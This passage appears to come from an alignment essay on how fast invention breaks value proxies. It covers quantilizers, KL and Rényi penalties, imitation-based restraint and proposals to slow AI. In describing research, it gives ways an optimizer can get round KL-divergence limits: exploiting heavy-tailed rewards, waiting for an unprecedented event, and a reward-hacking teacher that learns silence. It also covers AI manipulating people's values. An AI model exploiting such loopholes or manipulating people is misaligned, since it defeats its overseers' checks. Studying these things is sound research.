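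A first-mover advantage in settling space might not last, because a rival could later build a much faster probe. A probe travelling at half the speed of light takes 8.5 years to reach the nearest star, while one at 99% takes 4.3, so the faster probe could leave four years later and still arrive first. For the Andromeda galaxy, it could leave almost 2.5 million years later. The country that sends settlers may also lose control of them, since distance protects a colony from its founders as well as from other attackers. Britain lost its American colonies even though they were only weeks away by ship.

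### Effects of distance and effects of aims

Five thousand monks who settled at the nearest star for quiet couldn't get timely advice from Earth, appeal to its courts or rely on its police. If their founding rules contained a serious mistake, Earth wouldn't hear of the consequences for over four years. These difficulties come from distance, so the monks would face them even though their aims are modest.

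Speed, uniformity and the use of matter depend much more on what a settler wants. The monks can travel slowly and live on one asteroid. A steward that wants as much happiness as possible has a reason to convert every planet it finds, and to hurry, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach. If it is sure of its design, it will also send the same instructions everywhere. Armstrong and Sandberg observe that at most two stages might separate the original civilization from all its colonies, leaving little chance for the instructions to drift. That makes central control easier, but also means one error could reach billions of galaxies with nobody able to recall it.

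Restraint can therefore prevent the worst version of settlement, in which a single flawed plan covers everything, but it can't restore oversight across light-years. A civilization's own aims also don't fully determine how fast and how far it expands. One that would be content to leave the universe empty might still rush to occupy it for fear that someone worse would do so first.

### Keeping everyone at home

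Suppose a steward decides that nobody should leave the Solar System. It would use very little matter itself, but it would have to control everyone else. That control is easy today because few organizations can launch anything that far and everyone can see them do it. It becomes harder as energy gets cheaper. A one-kilogram package moving at 1% of light speed carries about as much energy as a large power station produces in 75 minutes, not counting losses or the means of slowing down. It would reach the nearest star in about 420 years. If the package contained a working replicator, one undetected launch would be enough to start settlement outside the Solar System.

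A permanent ban would therefore require permanent surveillance of anyone with a replicator and a power station, much as Bostrom and Shulman's limits on copying would require monitoring all hardware that could run a digital mind. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that some fugitives could leave too fast for anyone to catch, so a government determined to prevent escape would do best to reach their destinations first. It would send "police probes" to most of the reachable universe to stop anyone else from settling. Enforcing a policy of leaving the universe alone would then mean that one authority occupied nearly all of it.

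Guiding settlement might take less control than banning it. Groups with a legal way to leave would have less reason to hide, and a steward could concentrate on the few that refused its conditions. But inspection would be harder in one respect, because inspectors would have to work out what a probe will do centuries after it leaves, whereas under a ban any launch is a violation. People who want to escape the steward won't accept its licence, however generous, so guidance would take less control only if most would-be settlers would accept the rules.

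### Delay, shared rules and reserved regions

A temporary ban avoids the need for permanent surveillance. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, or without widespread approval. For resources within the Solar System, they suggest limits that could start automatically, for example when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Pultarova (2026), in *Don't turn the moon into the Wild West, scientists warn*, reports that researchers also want a moratorium on industrial exploitation of the Moon because moving too fast could do irreversible damage.

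Even someone who wants to settle everything would lose very little by waiting. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, the fastest probes can reach about 13 billion light-years. Leaving a year later shortens that by at most about one light-year, which puts roughly one galaxy out of 4.13 billion beyond reach. A century spent thinking carefully would put about a hundred out of reach. The larger risk is that someone breaks the agreement to wait, and this risk grows as more groups become able to launch probes. A delay is therefore most useful while few groups can leave, provided that people use the time to decide what to do next.

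Shared rules could last longer. The ideas in Freeland and Ahmed's draft include sharing benefits among countries, licensing, and an international body to check compliance. Countries may be most willing to agree before they know who will lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that two rivals racing to build superintelligence would each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them, but that the winner would no longer have a reason to share. Inspectors could enforce such rules within the Solar System. Settlers going beyond it would have to take the rules with them, perhaps built into their machines, and Earth could not quickly fix a bad rule. A short rule that every settlement must let its inhabitants change their laws would be safer than a detailed code, because the inhabitants could then correct mistakes locally.

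Reserved regions require less agreement about how people should live. Freeland and Ahmed's draft raises the possibility of international preserves for places of special scientific, historical or cultural interest on the Moon. On a larger scale, settlers could leave most stars untouched so that later generations could use them differently if the first plans turned out badly. Telescopes could monitor a reserve in the Solar System, but evidence of an intrusion in Andromeda would take 2.5 million years to arrive. Growth would also put pressure on a reserve. If settlers set aside half of all matter and their use of matter doubled every 20 years, using up the reserve would allow only 20 more years of growth.

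## An aligned AI that speeds up invention

The ventilator, the copied mind and the interstellar probe count as exogenous novelty because they could arrive regardless of what a steward wanted. New technology is harder to classify this way when the steward does most of the inventing. Suppose people ask an aligned AI, one that sincerely tries to do what they want, to cure dementia. It finds a technique for restoring lost memories that can also write false ones. Courts then have to decide how much to trust a witness's testimony, and widows have to decide whether to use the technique to ease their grief. The AI didn't look for these problems or choose them to get a high score, but without it people might not have faced them for another fifty years.

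### Dai's argument and the replies

In 2018 Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, argued that human values probably share a weakness with machine-learning systems. An image classifier can be accurate on ordinary photographs but fail on unusual ones and on adversarial examples, which are inputs found by searching for ones it gets wrong. Dai suspected that people, too, judge sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, surrounded by many that they would judge badly.

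Even an AI that was trying to help could take people out of that region. It might give them so much power, or put them in such new situations, that their moral development couldn't keep up. Their values would no longer apply, or would give essentially random answers. It might also offer them things they couldn't resist, such as stronger versions of video games and social media. An AI that tries to find out what people like most is in effect searching for adversarial examples to their values. If people asked it for moral arguments, it might find ones that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

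The argument therefore contains both causes of proxy failure. If a steward tests a million games and keeps the one that people find hardest to stop playing, the damage comes from optimization, and a less thorough search would reduce it. The dementia cure is an example of the other cause, new technology, because any cure that worked this way would raise the same questions, however hard the steward had searched for it.

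Dai conceded that some of these problems, including new addictions, would arise without AI, but claimed that AI would by default make them much worse by speeding up technology more than it speeds up people's understanding of how to handle it. If AI sped up both equally, this part of the argument would fail.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the analogy is weaker than it seems. He expected people's quick intuitions to be horribly wrong outside their present surroundings, but people can also reason explicitly and notice when a case is strange. Explicit reasoning has worked well in environments far from the one humans evolved in, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures very similar to their training images.

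Dai answered that reasoning might eventually reach the right judgements if people had enough time and friendly company, though perhaps only for the few who are especially good at it. In the short and medium run, it is often wrong. Intuition and reasoning can check each other, but they can also make the same mistake, as when people believe what suits them. Dai cited cults, conspiracy theories and Nazism as cases in which humans had already exploited this weakness, and expected the defence to hold up worse against a stronger optimizer.

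Shah's evidence is strongest for questions where mistakes show up in practice. Engineers learned to reason about orbits partly because rockets missed when the reasoning was wrong. A bad theory of death is not tested this way. Doctors did reason their way to a usable definition of death, but only about 16 years after the first ventilators, and they still had no agreed account of why it was right. This supports Shah's view that reasoning can cope, but also Dai's concern about how long it takes.

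Paul Christiano, who was developing methods for making AI try to do what its operators want, accepted most of the premises, including that people behave badly in some situations and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. He disagreed mainly about priorities. He thought his own work on alignment was the better use of his time, and that the remedies for bad human judgement would look quite different from those for faulty software. Shah added that researchers who improve safety step by step alongside AI's abilities can leave this problem to the future. Dai replied that they should at least acknowledge it.

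Another objection in the discussion was that people's values can't be wrong, since they are the standard of right and wrong. Someone comparing two completely alien situations might just be indifferent. Dai's tentative answer was that values apply to people's mental models of the world, and that in a sufficiently alien situation those models break down, leaving nothing to evaluate. Indifference wouldn't help much in practice anyway, since a doctor beside a ventilator still has to leave it on or switch it off.

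### A century of progress in a decade

Christiano and Shah's division of labour assumes that people will have time to deal with the problem later, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that they may have very little. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025 the efficiency of AI models was improving about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run them was growing 2.5-fold. Together these could multiply the work AI does by 25 each year. This growth has little effect on science while AI does a small share of the research. Once AI matches the combined research effort of humans, which MacAskill and Moorhouse thought likely within two decades, total effort would start growing at roughly AI's rate.

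More effort doesn't bring proportionally more progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard model from economics:

*growth rate of technology = α Sᵏ / Aᵇ*

where *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology already reached and *α* is a constant. They set *k* at 0.75, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and *b* at 2.4, because people find the easy ideas first. To make progress ten times faster, effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It must then grow by 40% a year as ideas get harder to find, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. The total is about 620. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000 to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

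| Decade after AI matches human research | Growth per year | Growth over the decade |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for a century of progress | about 2-fold | 600 to 1,000-fold |
| Needed, allowing for physical limits | about 2.5-fold | 10,000-fold |
| Conservative forecast | 5-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Aggressive forecast | 25-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

Even the conservative forecast allows for much faster invention, although it assumes that developers can no longer enlarge their training runs and that AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

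The weakest step is from thinking to technology. A footnote describes a model in which some research depends on experiments that can't be run in parallel, so progress depends on the logarithm of effort. Ten million times the effort then makes progress only about 13 times faster, even if ideas don't get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that on this model their case "no longer seems clear". They reply that progress could be uneven, with mathematics and computer science advancing quickly while drug trials take as long as they do now.

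In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, published direct evidence about one part of this argument after examining internal data at Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If so, the models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help.

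METR also cautioned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Anthropic removed most of the findings that METR considered most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The same post acknowledges that someone who looked only at publicly released models could argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed apart from one jump, but the unreleased models rule this out.

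The gap between Greenblatt's figure and METR's matters less for MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument than it seems to, because their conservative forecast doesn't require AI to improve faster than before. The estimates matter more for predicting when AI will match human researchers, which it had not done by November 2026. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR as finding that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

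### Which decisions can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate how faster invention affects decision-making by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course. Because people's brains and institutions don't speed up with technology, living through the compressed decade would be like living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

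Superintelligent advisers could take over some of the work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends leaving a problem to them if they will arrive before it does and no opportunity will close in the meantime. Searching by hand for new drugs can often wait, because AI will soon do it better. Preventing a coup can't wait, because someone might seize a country with the help of a moderately capable AI and would then control the wiser AI that came later. Some rules may also need attention now. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, which may influence how many they build, and early rules on resources in space could last for decades. Sometimes people can postpone the problem itself until they have better advice.

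MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology for shaping human preferences to come late, so they see limited value in preparing for it now. Dai's argument is a reason to doubt this. An AI that learns what people respond to can change what they want without new brain science, and flattering chatbots already have a mild effect of this kind on people's judgement. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves list extremely persuasive AI among the early problems, and persuasion is hard to separate from shaping preferences.

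### Which technologies, how fast and in what order

An aligned AI that speeds up invention affects which technologies arrive, how fast they arrive and in what order. It has the least control over which ones arrive, so in this respect the novelty is exogenous. If memory editing is possible and many people want it, someone will probably develop it eventually, even if the AI refuses to. To prevent that permanently, the AI would have to watch every laboratory.

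The steward is partly responsible for the pace of invention. If it brings memory editing forward from 2090 to 2040, people get the cures fifty years earlier, but also the problems. How much harm this does depends on whether people would have used those fifty years to prepare, for example by working out rules for edited memories. Waiting would not have helped if nobody would have thought about the question until the first patients had been treated.

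To see what changing the pace of invention can achieve, suppose twelve technologies each break an important value proxy, and people need 16 years to repair each one, about as long as doctors took to define brain death.

| Twelve technologies arrive over | Years to repair each proxy | Most proxies broken at once | Total years of broken proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A century | 16 | 2 | 192 |
| Two decades | 16 | 10 | 192 |
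| A decade | 16 | 12 | 192 |
| A decade | 4 | 5 | 48 |

Slowing invention doesn't change the total time proxies spend broken, because each one still stays broken for 16 years, but it does mean fewer are broken at once. This could matter a great deal, since legislatures and courts can handle only so many hard questions at a time, and having too many would probably lengthen the repairs. A broken definition of death is also easier to live with if people still agree about what a person is. Repairing proxies faster reduces both the number broken at once and the total time they spend broken.

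The order of invention therefore matters, because some technologies could make the repairs faster. It's also what a steward can most easily change. MacAskill and Moorhouse say there is "nothing fully inevitable" about the order in which people develop different uses of AI, since much depends on which projects get investment. Without stopping anyone else's research, a steward could develop a reliable test for edited memories before anyone can edit them. Courts could then go on using testimony much as they do now. If the steward left the order alone, AI would still affect it, because AI speeds up fields that rely on reasoning and simulation more than fields that need slow experiments.

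Changing the order of inventions has limits as a remedy. A test for edited memories and a method of editing them may depend on the same discovery, so the first may quickly lead to the second. Tools for moral reasoning have a similar problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. Later work suggested that the chatbot succeeded mainly by citing relevant facts. This is encouraging, but facts are less useful for settling whether deleting a copied mind is killing, and an AI that can change people's minds on such questions could also lead them to the wrong answer. Dai pointed out that an AI can learn to manipulate people more easily than it can learn to defend them against manipulation, because a manipulator can easily check whether it has succeeded.

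### Change without a steward

A steward's influence over pace and order also shrinks if many other organizations use AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose influence without any AI seizing power or anyone planning it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* summarizes the argument that competition has mostly served people well, by making products cheaper and more varied, but that this could reverse once governments, economies and cultures no longer need human participation. People would voluntarily hand over one function after another to more competent AI systems until they had little control left.

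A company that keeps human managers may lose customers to one that replaces them with faster and cheaper AI, so its owners may make the same change even if they dislike it. A government that depends on people's work and taxes has a practical reason to keep them healthy and educated, but that reason weakens if machines produce nearly all the wealth. Profit and national income are decent value proxies today partly because companies and governments need people as workers and customers, and both measures could keep rising after that need had gone.

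No company in this example searches for an extreme state of society. The companies cause the change together, but none could prevent it by holding back, so the novelty is exogenous to each of them. If an aligned steward declined to influence the economy, profit would determine the order of inventions. The outcome isn't certain, because MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect customers to prefer honest and reliable AI, which would give companies a reason to supply it. But customers can reward only what they notice, and they may not notice the loss of influence in this scenario because it is gradual.

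### Proposals to slow AI development

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a stop or a pause, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reads the statement as a request to prepare for slowing down later. The signatories' reason was that competition puts every company and country under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people acting separately in their own interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

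In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further and proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes the two proposals that most directly affect the pace of AI development. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future models. The authorities could also block a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself, and it postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

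These proposals aim mainly to keep AI under human control and out of the wrong hands, and would protect value proxies only incidentally. Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every three months, and each generation has to wait another three before it can help build the next. AI would improve half as fast if research stopped during each wait, but the slowdown would probably be smaller because older models could continue the research. Even if all technology slowed by half, the century of progress would take two decades, and in the invented example the number of proxies broken at once would fall only from twelve to ten. But the waiting period doesn't cover research outside AI, so a new model could spend those 90 days developing the technique for editing memories.

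Linking safeguards to abilities leaves a similar gap. A model that obeyed its operators, resisted theft and refused to help with weapons could pass every test and still be the kind of aligned AI that Dai was worried about. The proposals would help indirectly, though, because people who lose control of AI also lose the chance to repair their proxies.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large companies can absorb the fixed costs while small ones can't, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his earlier view, from September, that product liability should discipline AI companies instead of a system of approvals. The objection about costs is a reason to exempt small models, though small models can be dangerous too. Liability suits cases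 where a defective product injures someone, but it offers little protection to value proxies. The ventilator, for example, made death harder to define while working as its makers intended, so nobody could have sued them for that.

Others think the plan is too weak. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* expresses doubt that careful operation can make such systems safe. A ban that worked everywhere would prevent most of the acceleration, including the cures it would bring. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that rules in one country could simply benefit countries without them. The president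 would also probably veto new US laws, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects an override to be hard, although four in five Americans want to keep safety rules even if they slow development.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest two other ways to lower the peak rate of change. A country or alliance with a strong lead could slow down during the most dangerous period, especially if it had credibly promised to share the benefits with its rivals. Developers could also improve AI software faster now, so that less room for improvement remains when AI takes over the research. This would spread the change over more years, but it conflicts with slowing down today. It would help protect value proxies only if people used the early years to repair them.

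A slowdown designed for that purpose would apply to particular technologies. The steward could release its dementia cure but hold back the ability to write new memories until courts had rules for it. It would be hard to know when people are ready. A regulator can test whether a model helps someone build a weapon, but has no comparable test of whether a society can cope with edited memories. Complete agreement would be too strict a standard, because people still disagree about brain death, and a steward that required agreement would still be withholding the ventilator.

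## A restrained optimizer in a world that has changed

If nobody can tell when people are ready for a new technology, a steward could at least limit how hard it optimizes after the technology arrives. Researchers have described several of these limits precisely enough to calculate what they guarantee. They designed most of them to stop an optimizer from seeking out extreme states, so a world that technology has already changed is a demanding test.

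### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. It chooses in four steps:

1. Take a trusted distribution of actions, such as everything a person might do, weighted by how likely they are to do it.
2. Rank the actions by the proxy.
3. Keep the top fraction *q*, for example the best 1%.
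4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its original probability.

Someone might tell an AI to reduce cancer rates, and the highest-scoring plan might be to make people die of something else first. A maximizer would choose that plan, but a quantilizer probably wouldn't, because people hardly ever do such a thing.

The guarantee follows from the third and fourth steps. Let *γ(a)* be the probability of action *a* in the trusted distribution. The actions that survive the cut have a total probability of *q*, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by *q* to make them add up to 1. The rest get zero. No action therefore ends up with a probability *p(a)* above *γ(a)/q*. If *c(a)* is the harm an action does that the proxy overlooks, and *c(a)* is never negative, then

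*Σ p(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a)*

The expected harm is at most the trusted distribution's expected harm divided by *q*. Keeping the top 10% of actions therefore multiplies expected harm by at most 10, and keeping the top 1% by at most 100. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or which actions cause it.

Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher expected proxy score while guaranteeing this for every possible kind of harm. Picking the best of 100 random options also multiplies the risk by at most 100, since a dangerous option can win only if it is among the 100 draws. But in the earlier calculation, which assumed a familiar world and normal errors, the best of 100 had an expected value of 2.24, while a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% would get 2.38.

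If one ordinary action in a million leads to disaster, the quantilizer's risk with *q* = 0.01 is at most one in 10,000. If a new technology then raises the ordinary risk to one in 1,000, perhaps because a common laboratory procedure can now release something lethal, the quantilizer's limit rises to one in 10. The steward could give up optimization altogether by setting *q* to 1, but the risk would still be one in 1,000, ten times the old limit. Restoring the old limit would require a *q* of 10, and *q* can't be more than 1.

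Restraint limits how much optimization multiplies the risk of ordinary behaviour, but it doesn't make ordinary behaviour safe again. A quantilizer might do better than its guarantee. If the proxy still ranked disasters low, optimizing would make the steward safer than acting normally. But people want the guarantee for cases where they can't assume the proxy still ranks disasters correctly.

MIRI's summary mentions two other weaknesses. The first is that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a harm requires two particular actions in a row, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% each time can make it 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely. Taylor gave the example of an AI that buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer happens to record the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million minutes it runs them as a program. Each trade is ordinary, but some sequences could form a dangerous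 program that random trading would practically never produce.

The steward could avoid this by applying the 1% cut once, to its whole plan, but this would optimize each decision only slightly. In a plan with 100 independent and equally important decisions, each decision's proxy score would rise only a tenth as much as it would if the steward applied the cut to that decision alone.

The other weakness appears when ordinary actions have very high stakes. Leaving home a minute later might prevent one fatal accident or cause another. These effects roughly cancel out for someone acting normally, but a quantilizer might multiply the harms without multiplying the benefits. New technology could make such situations more common by giving everyday choices larger consequences, both good and bad.

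### Where trusted distributions come from

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare the trusted distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Someone who picks at random will almost certainly get a good one, but someone who searches for an extreme apple might find the rotten one. Their version of the guarantee assumes people are confident that the proxy's average error over the trusted distribution is below some number *c*. If the quantilizer keeps the top fraction *f*, it overestimates the value of its choice by at most *c/f* on average. People can therefore decide how much error *r* they will accept and set *f* to *c/r*.

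Demski and Garrabrant then ask where trusted distributions come from, and how anyone would estimate *c* or choose *r*. The obvious source is a record of what people have done and how it turned out, but such a record only describes the familiar range. Registering every citizen who applies to vote has worked well for a long time, but in the earlier example of copied minds it gives the copies a majority on day 20. The registrar's action hasn't changed, so a distribution based on past behaviour would still rate it as safe.

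People could build a new distribution from what they do after the technology arrives. That would take years of experience, some of it possibly disastrous, and they would have to agree on which actions had turned out badly. Doctors in 1960 had plenty of experience with ventilators but no agreed way to judge whether switching one off had been a mistake.

New technology could also weaken the quantilizer's protection against delegating to a maximizer. A common objection to AI that settles for "good enough" is that building a maximizer is a good enough way to reach almost any goal. MIRI replies that a quantilizer can avoid this if delegating to a maximizer is bizarre under the trusted distribution. It would be bizarre for a person in 2015, but it might be one of the most ordinary things to do in a world where people let powerful AI systems make decisions for them every day. Demski and Garrabrant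 add that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers.

GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, an online reference entry, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but language-model developers do use a related limit.

### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

The usual penalty for moving a language model away from its reference policy, often the model as it was before this stage of training, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

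*KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))*

For each action, the formula takes the logarithm of how many times more likely it is under the new policy *π* than under the reference *π₀*. It then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the action's probability under *π*. A policy can therefore make a rare action enormously more likely with little effect on the average, provided the action remains fairly rare.

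Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy's scores under the reference policy have a heavy tail, a policy can reach any average score while keeping its KL divergence from the reference as close to zero as you like. If the heavy tail comes from the proxy's errors, that policy may be no better than the reference by the true standard.

Suppose the chance of a score above *t* is 1/*t*³. A score above 1,000 then normally occurs once in a billion responses. A policy that produces one every hundred responses raises its average score by about 10 or more, for a KL divergence of 0.15. The same gain takes less KL divergence when it comes from rarer, higher scores. With scores above a million, the policy needs only one in 100,000 responses, and the KL divergence falls to 0.0003.

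However, the two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. They searched for strange text that one of the models would overrate, but the best they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by only 0.02. They couldn't search every possible text, and future reward models may differ. Their theorem that a KL penalty works when errors have light tails also assumes that the errors are independent of the true value, which they doubt is true in practice.

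*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a remedy by replacing KL with the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable "order". At order 1, it is the same as KL. Higher orders give more weight to actions that have become much more likely, and at infinite order only the largest increase counts, which is what a quantilizer limits. The paper proves that a fixed budget of any order above 1 limits how far the average proxy score can rise, even for many heavy-tailed scores, though the theorem doesn't cover power laws like the 1/*t*³ example.

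They also trained a small language model on scores made heavy-tailed by raising them to powers such as 8. With a KL penalty, a stronger reward model's rating of the responses rose at first and then collapsed. With penalties based on divergences of order 2 to 10, the rating typically rose and levelled off. Part of the improvement may come from stronger restraint, since they gave the penalty the same weight throughout and the divergence never gets smaller as the order rises.

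The table applies these limits to the earlier example. Each budget is log 100, about 4.6, the amount a quantilizer uses when it keeps the top 1%. The figures show how likely a disaster could become if the optimizer used its whole budget to cause one.

| | No optimization | Quantilizer | Rényi, order 2 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar world | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% | 38% |
| Changed world | 0.1% | 10% | 32% | 75% |

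The choice of penalty matters a great deal in both worlds. But every penalty measures distance from the reference policy, so a steward that never departed from that policy would incur no penalty and still face the risk in the first column.

### Imitating people in situations they have never faced

The table assumes that the reference policy is known exactly. In practice, it is often a model trained to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that new situations weaken a penalty based on such a model.

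Suppose something happens that has never happened before. Everything the imitator has seen is equally consistent with a person who goes on behaving sensibly and one who behaves sensibly until that event and then does something wild. A careful imitator can't rule out the second person, so it gives the wild behaviour some probability, and more if the behaviour is simple to describe. An optimizer can wait for the event and then switch to the wild behaviour, and the switch increases its KL divergence from the imitator only once. Cohen and colleagues prove that the size of this increase is limited mainly by how simple the event and the optimizer's goal are to describe. More training data barely helps, because there is always some simple event that hasn't happened yet.

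The proof is about an ideal reasoner that nobody could build, so the paper also tests an ordinary language model. The model played a teacher and earned rewards when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With the larger of two KL budgets, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing back. This used little of the KL budget, because once both had been silent for a few turns, the imitator predicted more silence. Another language model compared the transcripts with those of the untrained teacher and judged the untrained one better 89% of the time, so training had made the behaviour worse, though not catastrophic.

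In this argument, the optimizer has to wait for something unprecedented, and a period of rapid invention would produce such events constantly. New technology would then both raise the risk of ordinary behaviour and weaken the restraint, which is the kind of interaction the four-way comparison is meant to detect.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator, which keeps every plausible model of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. For example, a steward built this way might have to keep or delete an idle copy of someone's mind. If one model gives a 90% probability that the person would keep the copy and another gives 20%, the steward keeps it with a probability of 20%, deletes it with a probability of 10%, and asks for help the other 70% of the time. If one model gives keeping the copy a probability of 100% and the other gives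 deleting it 100%, the lowest probability for each action is zero and the steward can only ask.

This avoids the loophole in theory, since the optimizer can't exploit an action that any plausible model rules out. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it may leave no permitted action, and nobody has found a practical way to build it. They cite a proof that requests for help become rare over time. That proof assumes that one of the models describes the person correctly, but even then the person may not know what to do.

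### Lasers, acid and the worst case

A method that stays close to what people already do also gives up improvements that people would welcome. Stuart Armstrong gave the example of an AI that learns to treat cancer by watching surgeons operate with scalpels. Its score after each operation depends on roughly how many cancer cells remain. It can cut out the tumour with a scalpel, remove it more thoroughly with a laser, or dissolve the patient in acid. The acid would score best because it leaves the fewest cancer cells, but staying close to what the surgeons do would rule out the laser as well as the acid.

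One way to tell them apart is to use several value functions that all fit the familiar cases, and choose the option whose worst score is highest. With invented scores:

| | Cancer cells removed | Patient's later health | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalpel | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Laser | 95 | 90 | 90 |
| Acid | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The steward picks the laser, which an imitator would never have tried. The quantilizer is a special case of this rule. Taylor showed that if you know only a limit on the proxy's average error over a trusted distribution, the choice with the best worst case is either to use a quantilizer or to do nothing. She assigns a value of zero to doing nothing, whatever people's true values are.

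That assumption fails when doing nothing is unfamiliar too. Suppose a million copies of one mind are running on a city's computers, using electricity that would keep 1,000 hospital patients alive. Deleting all but one copy kills 999,999 people if each copy counts as a person, and nobody if the copies together count as one. The worst-case rule leaves them running and accepts 1,000 deaths. But it may switch to deletion if we add a third view, on which idle copies suffer so much that running them is worse than killing them. The rule always gives an answer, but that answer depends on which alarming views someone thought to include.

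Under a stricter rule, the steward would act only if every value function preferred the action to doing nothing. This rule can paralyse the steward, especially if Wei Dai is right to suspect that people judge sensibly only in a small region of possible situations. Outside that region, some plausible value function will probably object to almost anything, so the steward would do nothing and the 1,000 patients would die.

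In Armstrong's own approach, the AI looks at what usually goes along with a high score, so no one has to write down the second value function in advance. Patients whose operations went well tend to survive, live for years, thank the surgeon and pay more tax. Armstrong called this a "web of connotations". Laser surgery keeps most of the web intact, whereas acid destroys it. The web also indicates how far to optimize. An AI could reduce patients' pain while less pain goes along with a better life, and stop before drugging them into permanent bliss. A quantilizer has no comparable guide for setting *q*.

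Some of the connections are accidental or bad. People who survive cancer are more likely to get dementia later because they live longer. An AI that preserved all the connections would make sure that its patients kept their usual risk of dementia, and might nag them to file their tax returns. Armstrong proposes letting people say which features the AI may ignore, and having the AI make small changes first and larger ones after more feedback. He calls the general task of carrying values over to new situations "value extrapolation".

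This approach works for the laser because one of the new options keeps the important connections. No option does so for a brain-dead patient on a ventilator, because the ventilator has already separated the heartbeat from any chance of waking up. Leaving it on preserves the heartbeat, while switching it off preserves the old link between a dead brain and a stopped heart. An AI could usefully notice that connections had broken, but it would have to ask people which ones mattered.

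### Asking for help

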